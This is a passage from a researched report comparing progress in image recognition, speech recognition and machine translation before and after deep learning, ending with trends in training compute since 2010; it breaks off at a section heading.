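ImageNet had a detection contest from 2013, with 200 categories. Park and colleagues give winning scores of 23 in 2013, 44 in 2014, 62 in 2015, 66 in 2016 and 73 in 2017. The gap between the winning score and 100 shrank by about 23 per cent a year. This was slower than the fall in classification error, but still quick for a task that had seemed stuck.

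The near-doubling in 2014 came partly from extra training data. The organisers could estimate how much because an Amsterdam team's 2013 system was also trained on the larger 2014 set. The extra data raised that system's score from 22.6 to 26.3, and the team's new method reached 32.0 with the same data, so the team gained more from the new method than from the extra data.

### New photographs and wrong labels

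From 2012 to 2017 every team was tested on the same hidden photographs, so researchers could have been learning the peculiarities of that collection instead of getting better at recognising objects. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested this directly by collecting new photographs with the original procedure and running existing systems on them. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but the systems ranked in almost exactly the same order. Each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new one.

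Later systems lost less accuracy on new photographs than earlier systems did, whereas they should have lost more if they had improved mainly by adapting to the old test. The ranking and the direction of progress are therefore sound, but the size of a relative reduction in errors can differ between the tests. For example, if a system has an error rate of 30 per cent on the old photographs and 43 per cent on the new ones, and its successor has 20 and 32, the successor gains 10 points on the old test and 11 on the new. The relative reduction, however, is 33 per cent on the old test and only 26 per cent on the new. The yearly rates in the table may thus be somewhat higher than they would be on new photographs.

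Wrong labels could distort the rates in the opposite direction, by hiding progress in the last years of the contest. When the organisers checked 1,500 test photographs by hand, they found five wrong labels, or 0.3 per cent. If this 0.3 per cent is subtracted from each year's error rate, the remainder fell by 41 per cent a year from 2012 to 2015 and by 23 per cent a year from 2015 to 2017, which is almost the same slowdown as before. Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, but a true rate above 1 per cent is very unlikely. The slowdown would disappear only if about 1.8 per cent of the labels were wrong, six times the share the organisers found.

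The check covered only labels that were plainly wrong. Some photographs show more things than five guesses can cover, and some categories are hard even for people to tell apart. One trained person who labelled 1,500 of the photographs had a top-5 error of 5.1 per cent, and the winning systems did better than that from 2015 onwards. The lowest achievable error is therefore higher than 0.3 per cent, and some of the slowdown after 2015 may reflect the limits of the test.

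Since the contest ended, researchers have mostly reported top-1 accuracy, which counts only a system's first guess. The best score passed 90 per cent in 2021 and reached about 91 per cent in 2022, with systems that had trained on far more pictures than the contest provided. Because scores can't rise much further, researchers in 2025 and 2026 mainly use ImageNet to compare network designs and training methods. Developers of the leading AI models now usually test them on harder tasks, such as answering questions about charts and diagrams.

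## Did speech recognition improve faster with neural networks?

Microsoft's first large deep network for telephone conversations got 16.1 per cent of the words wrong in 2011. By 2017 the best system got 5.1 per cent wrong, a fall of about 17 per cent a year. Older methods had improved faster than that in the early 1990s, and again in 2003 and 2004. Speech recognition therefore did not speed up as clearly as image recognition did, though progress seems to have been slow just before deep networks arrived.

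### The government tests

Most of the early record comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tested speech recognisers from the late 1980s to 2009. Laboratories ran their systems on the same recordings, and NIST calculated each system's word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) describes how researchers moved on to harder tasks as error rates fell, so the record consists of a separate short series for each task.

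An early task, Resource Management, used questions to a naval database, read aloud and limited to a vocabulary of 1,000 words. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) reports that the best error rate on it fell from roughly 20 per cent to 3.6 per cent in about four years. The next task used sentences from the Wall Street Journal and later from other business publications, and its vocabulary grew from 5,000 words to an unlimited number. In the 1995 test, the best system had an error rate of 6.6 per cent with a microphone close to the speaker's mouth and about 24 per cent with a cheap one, while people's error rates stayed below 1 per cent with both.

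Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers on a set topic, was much harder. The error rate fell from about 67 per cent in 1994 to roughly 40 per cent by 1996, which Lippmann attributes to more training data and better modelling. He also describes an experiment that shows why the task was difficult. People held a conversation and later read out a transcript of it. The recogniser got 52.6 per cent of the words wrong in the conversation but only 28.8 per cent in the reading, although the speakers and words were the same.

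The lowest error rate on radio and television news fell from 16.2 per cent in 1997 to 13.5 per cent in 1998 (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998, *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*).

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, then funded a programme called EARS with very ambitious targets. *STT Overview* (Woodland, 2004) lists a fivefold cut in errors on telephone conversations in five years and a threefold cut on broadcasts in three and a half. Both targets required cutting errors by about 27 per cent a year, and the programme's survival depended on meeting them.

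The teams came fairly close. The best system in the 2003 test of telephone speech had an error rate of 20.4 per cent. A year later IBM's system reached 16.1 per cent on the same recordings, a reduction of 21 per cent. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) attributes the improvement to technical advances and about ten times as much training data. A joint team from the American company BBN and the French laboratory LIMSI cut its errors on telephone speech by 22.8 per cent in the same year, according to Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005). BBN made a similar gain on broadcast news, and extra training data contributed most, according to *The BBN RT04 English Broadcast News Transcription System* (Nguyen, Xiang and colleagues, 2005).

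### Did accuracy stop improving in 2001?

In May 2010 Robert Fortner argued in a widely read blog post, *Rest in Peas*, that progress in speech recognition had stalled. Citing NIST's results, he put the accuracy of conversational speech recognition at 80 per cent in 2001, against up to 98 per cent for people. He wrote that more data and computing power had made no difference, and that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had found the situation unchanged in 2006. DARPA had moved its money elsewhere, and NIST had last tested conversational speech in 2002. He concluded that the statistical approach of the previous two decades had reached a dead end.

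Fortner had the date wrong. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists tests of telephone conversations until October 2004. The EARS results show that errors fell by more than a fifth in the last year of those tests, and more data was a major reason. From 2005 to 2009 NIST tested only recordings of meetings, so its series for telephone speech ends in 2004.

Systems may have improved between 2000 and 2003 even if their error rates stayed flat, because NIST used new recordings. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Seide and Li, 2012) reports results for the same systems on Switchboard conversations from both years' tests. The basic system of the older type had an error rate of 23.6 per cent on the 2000 set and 37.6 per cent on the 2003 set, while the best older system had rates of 17.1 and 25.2 per cent. With recordings that much harder,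 a system could have improved enough to make about a third fewer errors on the same speech and still shown no gain between the two tests.

Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of the speech company SpeechCycle, replied to Fortner in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*. He agreed that DARPA had ended some projects in 2001, but said that after the September 11 attacks it had funded a large new programme to interpret speech and text in many languages. He also objected that an accuracy figure means nothing without a defined task, since recognisers in telephone services could get well over 90 per cent of words right. He expected that if universities kept teaching the subject, "some smart kid from a university somewhere will figure out a smarter recipe".

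Pieraccini showed that the field was still active, but he gave no figures for progress on open conversation. Some evidence suggests that this progress was slow after 2004. The 2003 test had two parts, one from Switchboard and one from a later collection called Fisher. Microsoft's best system of the old kind, which Yu and colleagues used for comparison, had error rates of 18.6 per cent on the Fisher part and 25.2 per cent on the Switchboard part. Both are worse than the 16.1 per cent that IBM achieved on the whole test in 2004. Microsoft's system may not have been the best of its day, but a leading laboratory built it several years after IBM's.

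So Fortner was probably wrong about 2001 but may have been nearly right about the years just before he wrote. He may still have been wrong about the cause, because the slow years began when DARPA's programme and NIST's telephone tests ended. A loss of money and competition could explain them just as well as a shortage of ideas could.

### A neural network inside the old recogniser

The first successful deep networks replaced only the Gaussian mixtures and were trained on state labels from an older system. They predicted the state for each frame of sound from that frame and its neighbours, usually five on each side.

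This gave the probability of a state *s* given the sound *x*, whereas the hidden Markov model needs the probability of the sound given the state. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

$$p(x \mid s) = \frac{p(s \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(s)}$$

Here *p*(*s*) is the share of training frames with that label. The system leaves out *p*(*x*) because it is the same for every state and so doesn't affect which words the system chooses. The rest of the recogniser, including the language model and the search for the best sequence of words, could stay the same. Huang and his co-authors see this as a great advantage, because researchers could keep using decades of earlier work.

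Seide, Li and Yu (2011) applied this method to Switchboard, training a network with seven hidden layers on 309 hours of speech. On the Fisher part of the 2003 test, the error rate fell by about a third, from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. The network also cut errors by 26 per cent on voicemails and 28 per cent on teleconferences, which were less like its training data.

Hinton and colleagues show how the gain on the Fisher recordings built up:

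| System | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one frame at a time | 29.4% |
| The same, with five neighbouring frames on each side | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers, about as many weights | 19.6% |
| New state labels, made with the network itself | 18.6% |
| Two-thirds of the weights removed | 18.5% |

A network with one hidden layer at first performed worse than the mixture models it was meant to replace. The largest improvement, 6.1 points, came from arranging about the same number of weights in seven layers instead of one. Layer-by-layer pretraining added less than one point.

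Cutting the error rate by a third was impressive, but it amounted to less than two years' progress at the pace of 2003 and 2004. Microsoft's network had error rates of 18.5 and 27.5 per cent on the two parts of the 2003 test, which didn't beat IBM's result from 2004. IBM, though, had used nearly seven times as much training speech and a much more elaborate system, while Microsoft's network went through each recording once and didn't adjust for the speaker.

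The four research groups behind the 2012 review compared old and new systems on five tasks, with two test sets for Switchboard:

| Task | Hours of training speech | Old system | Deep network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard task, 2003 test (Fisher part) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Switchboard task, 2000 test | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 (old system: far more) | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
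| Bing voice search (share of sentences wrong) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The gains vary widely, partly because only some of the old systems adapted to each speaker's voice. The gains were smallest on YouTube and broadcast news, where the old systems did adapt, unlike the old Switchboard system in the table. A deep network learns to ignore many differences between speakers by itself, so it improved less on systems that already adjusted for them.

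The networks also made better use of data. Microsoft's network, trained on 309 hours of speech, did about as well as the company's best older system, which used 2,000 hours and speaker adaptation. The network's word error rate was 18.5 per cent on the Fisher recordings, against 18.6 for the older system, and 16.1 per cent on the 2000 test, against 17.1.

### Switchboard from 2011 to 2017

Later researchers mostly reported results on the Switchboard part of the 2000 test. After Microsoft's 16.1 per cent in 2011, error rates fell to about 14 per cent. IBM reached 8.0 per cent in 2015 and 6.6 per cent in 2016, and Microsoft reached 5.8 per cent later that year. Speech Technology's *Speech Recognition Nears Human Accuracy* reported 5.5 per cent for IBM in 2017, and Microsoft announced 5.1 per cent a few months later.

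*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Microsoft's paper on the 5.8 per cent system, shows where some of the improvement came from. A plain deep network, broadly like the one from 2011, had an error rate of 13.4 per cent. Giving the network a numerical description of each speaker's voice reduced this to 11.5 per cent, and training it on whole sequences of sounds instead of single frames reduced it to 10.2 per cent. Both steps had counterparts in the older systems, so this part of the progress came from adapting familiar ideas to neural networks.

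Replacing the plain network with a residual network, the design that had won the ImageNet challenge in 2015, cut the error rate to 8.6 per cent. The best single system combined the residual network with VGG, another design from image recognition. Recurrent networks did almost as well as convolutional ones.

Microsoft also used neural language models to choose between candidate transcripts, which cut the error rate from 8.6 to 7.4 per cent in one series of tests. The final system combined the outputs of many networks, which tend to make different mistakes. Laboratories had combined recognisers long before deep learning, and doing so takes much more computing, so a record set this way is weaker evidence of the quality of any single model. For the 5.1 per cent system, Microsoft added another network to the combination and let the language model use the whole conversation so far to predict the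 next words.

### Comparing machines with people

Microsoft based its 2016 claim of human parity on a human error rate of 5.9 per cent. To measure it, the researchers added the test recordings to a commercial transcription firm's weekly work without identifying them. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the result. Earlier papers had often cited a human error rate of 4 per cent, which Microsoft's researchers could trace only to a "personal communication".

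IBM then had several people work on each recording and measured a human error rate of 5.1 per cent, which Microsoft's system matched in 2017. The human rate depends on how carefully people transcribe and on the kind of conversation. Earlier researchers had found that very careful transcripts of the 2003 recordings differed from one another by 4.1 to 4.5 per cent, and quick ones by 9.6 per cent. When friends and relatives talked freely, Microsoft's transcribers had an error rate of 11.3 per cent and its system 11.0 per cent.

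About half of the errors counted against IBM's record system on the Switchboard benchmark came from the official transcripts and scoring rules. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, paid a linguist to correct the transcripts and changed some of the rules, such as those for contractions and sounds like "uh-huh". The error rate fell from 4.6 to 2.3 per cent without any change to the system. Under the new scoring, the two best human transcription services had error rates of 4.3 and 4.8 per cent. Most of the speakers in the test also appear in the standard training data, so a low error rate is weak evidence of how well a system will handle new voices.

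Researchers have since moved to other tests, and some of those also leave almost no room for improvement. Codesota's *Speech Recognition Benchmarks* (2026) reported error rates of 1.5 to 2 per cent for modern systems on the clean recordings of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, and called that test effectively solved. Error rates are two to three times as high for noisy, accented and multilingual speech, according to Codesota's *Speech Recognition*. Developers now compete mainly on these harder kinds of speech and on the speed of live transcription.

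### The rates before and after 2011

| Recordings | Period | Word error rate | Average reduction per year | Gain in log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Management | about four years to 1991 | 20% to 3.6% | 35% | 0.48 |
| Telephone | 1994 to 1996 | 67% to 40% | 23% | 0.56 |
| Telephone | 1996 to 2001 | 40% to 20% | 13% | 0.20 |
| Broadcast news | 1997 to 1998 | 16.2% to 13.5% | 17% | 0.21 |
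| Telephone, 2003 test | 2003 to 2004 | 20.4% to 16.1% | 21% | 0.29 |
| Telephone, 2000 test | 2011 to 2017 | 16.1% to 5.1% | 17% | 0.21 |

The figures for telephone speech before 2003 are rough, because the recordings changed and the score for 2001 is Fortner's. The rate of improvement after 2011 is also uncertain. If somebody already had a system with an error rate of 14 per cent in 2011, errors fell by only 15 per cent a year after that. But if faults in the official transcripts and scoring added two percentage points to every score, true errors fell by 22 per cent a year.

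Progress was faster in the early 1990s than with deep networks on either measure, but both tasks were new then and easy improvements were plentiful, as they were on Caltech-101 in image recognition. The late 1990s are a fairer comparison, and progress with deep networks was probably somewhat faster than it was then. It was not clearly faster than during EARS, but the EARS teams relied on a roughly tenfold increase in training data in a single year, which nobody could have repeated for long, while progress with deep networks continued at a similar pace for six years.

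## Did machine translation improve faster with neural networks?

Machine translation probably did improve faster with neural networks, although BLEU, the field's usual score, hardly shows it. On a 100-point scale, human raters scored the best systems of 2012 about ten points higher than those of 2007. In 2016, Google's switch from a phrase-based system to a neural one closed about 60 per cent of the gap between the old system and human translators.

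### Phrase-based translation from 2007 to 2012

Most of the record of progress in machine translation comes from WMT, a yearly contest that began as a workshop in 2006. The organisers release new texts each year, teams translate them, and people judge the results. From 2007 the judges ranked five translations of a sentence from best to worst, so the results show which system won but not whether it was better than the previous year's winner. BLEU, an automatic measure of translation quality, doesn't reliably show this either, because its scores depend heavily on the texts.

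In *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (2014), Graham, Baldwin and colleagues avoided both problems. They compared the best systems of 2007 and 2012 for seven language pairs: German, French and Spanish into and out of English, and Czech into English. Almost a thousand online workers rated translations one at a time from 0 to 100, separately for fluency and for how well they matched the meaning of a human translation. The researchers deleted or moved words in some translations and discarded the ratings of anyone who failed to score these lower.

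To allow for changes in difficulty, they also had one current system translate the texts of both years. It did much worse on the 2012 texts, so they added its loss to the gain of the contest systems:

| | Meaning | Fluency | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of 2007 | 54.0 | 53.5 | 25.6 |
| Best systems of 2012 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 27.7 |
| Difference | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Correction for harder texts | 8.3 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
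| Estimated gain in five years | 10.3 | 10.4 | 13.5 |

The gain in meaning ranged from 3 points for English to German to 21 for Czech to English, which had started low.

Four-fifths of the average gain in meaning comes from the correction, which may be too large. The 2007 texts and their translations had been public for years, so the current system could have learned from them. Its BLEU score for Czech to English was 52.3 on the 2007 texts and 25.0 on the 2012 texts, a drop big enough to suggest that it may have. Two points a year is therefore closer to an upper limit than a central estimate.

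### The neural systems of 2014 to 2016

Researchers kept using the English-to-French texts from WMT 2014, which makes these BLEU scores roughly comparable:

| System | Year | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based, standard settings | 2014 | 33.3 |
| Phrase-based, with neural scores in the phrase table | 2014 | 34.5 |
| Neural | 2014 | 34.8 |
| Phrase-based, with a neural network choosing among 1,000 candidates | 2014 | 36.5 |
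| Google's neural system | 2016 | 41.2 |

The first score comes from *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, and the second and last come from a survey, *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017). The other two come from *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014). Its neural system beat the standard phrase-based one by 1.5 points, even though it lost points for every word outside its vocabulary. But the best phrase-based systems of the time scored higher, at about 37.

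Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio published a rival network in the same month. It used attention, which lets the decoder look back at the source words that matter most for the next word of the translation. It scored 36.2 against a phrase-based system's 35.6 on sentences containing only words in its vocabulary, but 28.5 against 33.3 on the whole test. So the neural systems of 2014 roughly matched ordinary phrase-based translation, with rare words as their main weakness. According to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), the first neural system to beat the best phrase-based result on these texts did so by 0.5 points.

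Sennrich and colleagues, the Edinburgh team that did well at WMT 2016, handled rare words by splitting them into shorter pieces. They also used their networks to translate ordinary news articles from the target language back into the source language, which produced extra sentence pairs for training. With this and other improvements, they gained 4.3 to 11.2 BLEU points over their own neural baselines.

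Google's system came out a few months later. Bilingual raters scored translations from 0 to 6 for the new system, the phrase-based system Google was then using, and human translators. For English to French, the phrase-based system averaged 4.9, the neural one 5.3 and people 5.5, so the neural system closed almost two-thirds of the gap. Across several language pairs, it closed about 60 per cent of the gap on average, which Google described as 60 per cent fewer errors. Google ran the test itself, using simple sentences without context.

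### BLEU and human ratings disagree

The best BLEU score on the English-to-French texts rose from about 37 in 2014 to 41.2 in 2016, or about 2 points a year. Graham and colleagues estimate a gain of 11 points for the same language pair in the five years to 2012, or 2.2 a year. By this measure, progress didn't speed up. The 41.2 also overstates the network's quality, because Google trained it directly to raise its BLEU score, and Google's human raters saw no improvement from that step.

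Human ratings, by contrast, suggest that progress sped up sharply with neural networks. If a good human translation would score 90 on the scale that Graham and colleagues used, the gap in meaning between machine and human translations shrank from 36 points to about 26 between 2007 and 2012, or by 6.5 per cent a year. At that rate, closing 60 per cent of the gap would take about 14 years. This figure is very rough, because the raters, sentences and systems were all different. But even if the true figure is half that, neural networks brought seven years' worth of progress in about two.

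The human ratings deserve more weight, because BLEU penalises correct translations that are worded differently from the reference translation. This probably lowered neural systems' scores more than those of phrase-based systems, which reuse fragments of existing translations. Newer automatic scores can mislead too. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human judges placed it considerably lower.

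### Languages with little translated text

The neural systems that won in 2016 had plenty of training data. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) found that neural translation was still weak when it had little training data or when the text differed from that data. Their neural system overtook the phrase-based one only when trained on about 24 million words, or roughly a million Spanish–English sentence pairs, according to *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2020). Many languages have much less data. The 2018 WMT contest, for example, supplied 208,000 sentence pairs for Turkish and English.

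A phrase table can reuse a phrase that occurred only once in its training text, but a neural network learns little from rare examples and easily overfits a small collection. *Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2016) found that an older statistical system strongly outperformed neural ones for four languages with little data. It proposed first training a network on a language pair with plenty of text, then continuing its training on the pair with little.

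Later work reduced the amount of data neural translation needed. A 2018 study put the minimum for reasonable English-to-Romanian translation at 13,000 to 28,000 sentence pairs. *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2019) argued that earlier comparisons had used networks poorly tuned for small datasets, and that a well-tuned network could beat phrase-based translation with far less text than researchers had thought.

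This weakness has now largely gone for many of these languages. The Chinese company Tencent reports in *Hy-MT3* (2026) that its newest translation model scores 92.7 out of 100 when translating between English and 64 languages with less data, compared with 94.8 for a set of mostly larger languages. AI judges gave these scores, so they are weaker evidence than human ratings. Koehn and Knowles were right about the systems of 2017, so the jump of 2014 to 2016 applied only to languages with a lot of translated text.

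### Why translation changed later

Translation began to change at least two years after speech and image recognition, although researchers in all three fields could buy the same GPUs. A shortage of translated text can't explain the delay for the major European languages. By 2014 the European Parliament's proceedings alone contained 61 million French words with English translations, and the WMT training data for French and English contained more than 1.3 billion. Translation must have needed new ideas or more compute.

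Translation was harder to fit to existing networks than image classification or speech recognition. An image classifier only has to pick a category, and the first deep networks for speech relied on the old recogniser for much of the work. A translation network has to turn a sentence of any length into another of a different length, often in a different order, and no part of the old system could do this for it. Sutskever and colleagues wrote in 2014 that deep networks, despite their success, could not map sequences to sequences. According to Google's paper, earlier attempts to translate with neural networks alone had been less accurate than phrase-based systems.

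The case for compute is that successive winning systems used much more of it. AlexNet trained on two GPUs for less than a week. Sutskever and colleagues used eight for about ten days, and Google used 96 for about a week. Google's system therefore needed roughly fifty times as many GPU-days as AlexNet, and its chips were also faster.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio trained their best attention-based network on a single GPU in about ten days. That GPU was roughly three times as fast as each of the two used for AlexNet, so AlexNet's pair could have done the same work in under three weeks, if their smaller memory had allowed it. Somebody who had thought of attention in 2012 could probably have matched phrase-based translation on sentences without rare words. The remedy for rare words was to split them into pieces, which didn't depend on faster chips either. A university team used this method to win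 most of the contests it entered in 2016.

The evidence therefore suggests that the delay was mainly due to missing ideas. Cheap chips were not enough by themselves. Compute probably explains more of Google's lead in 2016, and it may have made ideas like attention quicker to test. Sutskever co-authored both AlexNet and the 2014 translation network, so the delay may also have arisen partly because few people knew how to train such networks and they worked on other problems first.

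### From translation networks to language models

In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which uses attention instead of recurrence. It scored between 41 and 42 BLEU on the English-to-French test, less than a point above the 2016 system, though it needed far less training. Scores on this test had begun to rise more slowly about two years after the first successful neural systems. This is weak evidence that translation itself was improving more slowly, because BLEU scores had not reflected much of the earlier progress.

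General-purpose language models have since overtaken systems built only for translation. At WMT 2024, people almost always rated the best translations between 90 and 100, according to Slator's *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*. The organisers responded in 2025 by choosing harder texts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14 language pairs, and human translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15 pairs. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports that dedicated neural services such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below language models on every task.

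The 2026 contest was harder again because WMT (2026) asked systems to follow instructions about style, terminology and formatting, and counted failures as errors. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the human ratings for 16 language pairs. Translations that people wrote from scratch came first. Machine translations that people had corrected came eighth of 44 systems when every segment counted equally, and second when every document did. People's translations were available for only six of the pairs, so the ranking doesn't compare all entries on the same pairs.

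Machine translation is still worse when it depends on context outside the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 89 points on text-only documents but 75 on those that came with a video or screenshots, which the judges used to check the translation.

In Tencent's comparison, which covers newer models on 20 of the language pairs from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89.5 points and Microsoft's translation service scored 66.5. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest, at 92.6, and was also one of the two AI judges. None of these results shows how fast machine translation has improved since 2016, because the organisers keep making the test harder and nobody has repeated Graham and colleagues' correction over the whole period.

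### The three fields compared

The table gives yearly changes in error rates for images and speech. For translation, it gives BLEU points for English to French and the estimated gap between machine and human translation in human ratings. The first jump is the new method's improvement over the previous winner for images, over the same laboratory's basic older system for speech, and over the best phrase-based system for BLEU. For human ratings, it is the difference between Google's two systems.

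| Field | Rate before | First jump | Rate after | Years until the rate slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images: ImageNet top-5 error | −4% a year, 2010–12 (older methods) | −36%, 2012 | −40% a year, 2012–15 | 3 |
| Speech: word error rate on telephone calls | −13% a year, 1996–2001; −21%, 2003–04 | −32%, 2011 | −17% a year, 2011–17 | No slowdown by 2017 |
| Translation: BLEU | +2.2 a year, 2007–12 | At most +0.5, 2014 | About +2 a year, 2014–16 | About 2 |
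| Translation: gap to human quality | About −6.5% a year, 2007–12 | About −60%, 2016 | No comparable figures | Unknown |

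## How did the growth of training compute change around 2010?

Before 2010, the training compute of notable machine learning systems grew by about half each year. From 2010 to 2022 it more than quadrupled each year. Chips kept improving at roughly their old pace, so most of the extra growth came from researchers and companies running more chips for longer.

### How researchers estimate training compute

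Many papers don't state how much compute a system needed, so outsiders have to estimate it. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) does this in two ways, and AlexNet can illustrate both.

One way is to count the operations. Running AlexNet on one picture takes about 0.75 billion steps, each consisting of a multiplication and an addition, so the number of operations is twice that. Backpropagation takes about twice as much work again as running the network forwards, which triples the total. During training AlexNet went through 1.2 million pictures 90 times:

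$$1.2\times10^{6} \times 90 \times 0.75\times10^{9} \times 2 \times 3 \approx 4.9\times10^{17}$$

The other way starts from chip time. AlexNet trained on two GPUs for about five and a half days, or 475,000 seconds. Each GPU could do at most 1.58 trillion operations a second. Chips rarely reach their top speed in practice, and OpenAI assumed that these ran at a third of it:

$$2 \times 1.58\times10^{12} \times 475{,}000 \times 0.33 \approx 5.0\times10^{17}$$

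The two methods often agree well when both are possible, though OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. Some estimates are much less certain. For Google's 2016 translation system, chip time gives about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. OpenAI multiplied this by 32 because the version Google put into service had learned from far more text, but nobody outside Google knew exactly how much more compute that took.

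Both methods cover only the final training run. They leave out the trial runs in which researchers test ideas and settings, so training compute is a poor guide to how much compute went into research.

### The change in 2010

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected training compute estimates for 123 systems published since 1952. They looked for systems that had improved on earlier results and either had more than 1,000 citations or mattered in some other way. From 1952 to 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months, close to the rate in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.6 months across 77 systems of ordinary size. Starting the later period in 2012 leaves 72 systems and gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, so the choice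 between 2010 and 2012 hardly affects the growth rate.

Training compute that doubles every 21.3 months grows about 1.5-fold a year, while compute that doubles every 5.7 months grows 4.3-fold. Over six years, compute grows 10-fold at the old rate and more than 6,000-fold at the new one.

The growth rate of training compute changed around 2010, but Sevilla and colleagues found no moment around 2010 or 2012 when notable systems suddenly began to use far more compute than their predecessors. The database of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, shows no such jump for AlexNet either. AlexNet used about nine times as much compute as a language model published two years earlier, and slightly less than an image network published two months earlier.

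If the data are split in 2010, the two fitted lines almost meet. Splitting in 2012 leaves a gap, with the early line ending at 3 × 10¹⁵ operations and the later one beginning at 4 × 10¹⁶. A change of slope in 2010 would produce such a gap, because a single slow line fitted through 2011 runs below the fast-growing systems of its last two years.

The doubling time before 2010 is estimated from only 19 systems over 58 years. Even so, its 95 per cent confidence interval of 17 to 29 months is well above the interval of 4 to 9 months for the later period. Compute grew about seven billion-fold over those 58 years, so a tenfold error in the estimate at either end would change the doubling time by only about two months. When OpenAI extended its own analysis back to 1959, it also found a doubling time of about two years before 2012.

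The choice of systems is a bigger worry, because a list of noticed systems would exaggerate the growth if using a lot of compute became a good way to get noticed after 2010. Sevilla and colleagues expect that adding less-cited papers would, if anything, shorten the recent doubling time, since the largest recent systems grew more slowly than the rest. When they counted only systems that set a record for compute, the doubling time fell from 19.9 months before 2009 to 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016, though the second figure comes from seven systems.

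Nearly all of Epoch AI's entries for 2010 to 2012 are neural networks, and the ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011 are missing. The trend therefore shows how fast neural networks' training compute grew in those years, but not how much more compute they needed than the methods they replaced.

### Why estimates of the later growth differ

OpenAI's 2018 analysis found much faster growth, with compute doubling every 3.4 months. It covered 15 well-known systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero needed 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov argued that this growth had since almost stopped. The largest system of 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

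Sevilla and colleagues explain both results by a separate group of very large systems, which began with DeepMind's first AlphaGo in late 2015. These systems started with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the rest, and their compute then doubled only about every ten months. A trend line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero is very steep because it includes that one-off jump, while a line that starts at AlphaGo Zero is almost flat. The growth rate also depends on the period, since compute doubled every 4.5 months between 2012 and 2017 even for systems of ordinary size. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large systems by eye before choosing a statistical threshold to match, and they are not confident that the two groups are distinct.

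The disagreement also depends on what counts as training. Epoch AI's database now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a two-hundredth of OpenAI's estimate. The lower figure probably leaves out the games that the program played against itself to produce its training data, and those games took most of the compute. Using the lower figure, compute doubled every 5.8 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, and GPT-3 used almost 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, so Lyzhov's stall would disappear.

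CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in 2022 that the growth could not last long and might already be slowing, partly because training was expensive and chips were scarce. Epoch AI found in a 2024 update that growth had slowed slightly around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year, among systems that ranked in the ten largest when they came out. This estimate excludes two versions of AlphaGo.

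Growth has not slowed further since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest training run in Epoch's 2025 list of notable models, with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about a billion times as many as AlexNet needed.

| Estimate | Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
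|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | All | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Ordinary size | 2012–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Very large | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
| OpenAI | Well-known, high compute | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 12-fold |
| Lyzhov | Largest | 2018–2020 | Over 2 years | Under 1.4-fold |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest | 2018–2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2-fold |
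| Epoch AI | Largest language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

### How much of the growth was spending?

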